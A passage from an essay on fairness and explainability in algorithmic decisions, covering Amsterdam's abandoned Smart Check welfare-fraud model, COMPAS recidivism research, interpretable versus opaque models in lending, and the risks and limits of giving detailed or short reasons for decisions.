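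In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding the cases that deserved one. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has given a good explanation for why the bias reversed.

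The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. The inconclusive finding on bias is reasonable. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

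Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The decision to stop rested on an incomplete explanation of the system's social impact. Earlier, the council could object to the use of age only because the readable mechanism showed that age was in the model. But the charts couldn't show which of next year's applicants the model would wrongly flag.

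The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told MIT Technology Review that the council had always said the old process discriminated. Only the model had to be shown to be fair, so the decision is weak evidence of which was fairer. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than staff do, and it includes no results from the pilot.

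### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

In 2019 Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A post hoc explanation has to differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it perfectly could replace it. She also thinks readable models are often just as accurate when the features already mean something, as age and income do.

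The case for simple models is strong in predicting reoffending. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a model with two features, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They also showed short descriptions of defendants to 400 people recruited online, who predicted correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) with similar results, and their weighted sum of five features was correct 68% of the time.

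The finding about people held up less well than the one about simple models. In the original experiment, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback and asked about violent crime, people's accuracy was 60%, against 89% for both COMPAS and the simple model. Only 11% of defendants were rearrested for violent crime, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have scored about 89%. These experiments support replacing COMPAS with a readable model, but not with unaided human judgment.

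But a model can be too short. With two other sets of records, Lin and colleagues gave their model ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drinking problems, and it ranked people better. The model was still a weighted sum, so the added facts made it longer but not opaque. Images and free text are harder cases because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Nobody has a short formula that can read a chest X-ray, or question a patient as Microsoft's diagnostic system does.

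Popoola and Sheppard consider the tension between fairness, accuracy and explainability to be structural, not just a matter of engineering. It may still be close to zero for lending data with a few meaningful features. A lender can check by testing an interpretable model and a neural network on the same borrowers. Suppose the neural network would catch ten more of the 200 defaulters in group A without refusing anyone else. At a loss of 4,000 per default, it would save 40,000 for every 1,000 applicants. The lender could then decide whether that saving justifies using a model whose faults nobody can find by reading it.

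### What detailed reasons give away

Detailed reasons may help people cheat. If the applicant who scored 51 learns that each year at an address adds 2 points, she could write eight years on the form instead of three and pass with 61. But the risk varies by feature. The lender can check missed payments with a credit bureau, so knowing their weight wouldn't help her lie about them. And if she really raises her income to 49, she is presumably more likely to repay, which the lender should welcome. The argument for secrecy is strongest for features that are easy to fake and hard to verify, and a lender could deal with many of those by asking for documents such as proof of address.

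Explaining decisions is harder in fraud detection, because the person reading the explanation may be committing fraud and could use it to avoid detection. The DWP keeps the data behind its advances model secret for a similar reason. Amsterdam published the types of data it used, but its pilot was too short to show whether applicants would have changed their behaviour in response.

Explanations can also reveal private information about other people. A lender might try to reassure an applicant by describing a similar customer it approved, with an income of 41, one missed payment and four years at an address in the same street. The applicant may well recognize the customer. Impact figures also raise privacy problems, since a lender can't compare approval rates by ethnicity unless it collects or guesses people's ethnicity. In the Amsterdam arrangement, outsiders wrote the tests and the city ran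 them. This avoids handing over personal files, but the outsiders have to trust the city's answers. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its own results, though the differences didn't change the conclusions.

### Short reasons and true ones

A short explanation of a complicated model can be accurate and still leave out most of what happened. Suppose a lender uses 20 features, and a refused applicant is 30 points below the pass mark because each feature lowered her score by 1.5 points. A letter with four reasons, the most that the American commentary recommends, accounts for only 6 of those points. If she fixed all four problems, she would still be 24 points short. To avoid misleading her, the lender could add a sentence saying that these reasons explain a fifth of the shortfall, and could offer the full list to anyone who asks.

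Leaving things out of an explanation is less serious than getting them wrong, and we can tell whether a stated reason is wrong only by checking it against the mechanism. Northpointe's description of COMPAS was simple, and a lawyer could have used it to tell a client how much his age had counted. If Rudin and colleagues are right, being ten years older lowers the score by 0.56 for a man in his twenties and by 0.21 for a man in his fifties, so a single figure for both, though easy to understand, would be wrong for at least one of them.

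The reasons given for a system's decisions can't replace a count of their outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 proof that a broad class of post hoc explanation methods can't reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

Reliability figures need breaking down by group for a similar reason. In Broward County, COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race, giving the higher score to the person who reoffended sooner in roughly 62% of pairs for both Black and white defendants. Those figures don't show the gap in false positives or the difference between women and men. Of the women with high-risk scores, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so the same label overstated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use. Loomis had objected to a score that took gender into account, but the Wisconsin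 court allowed the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate.
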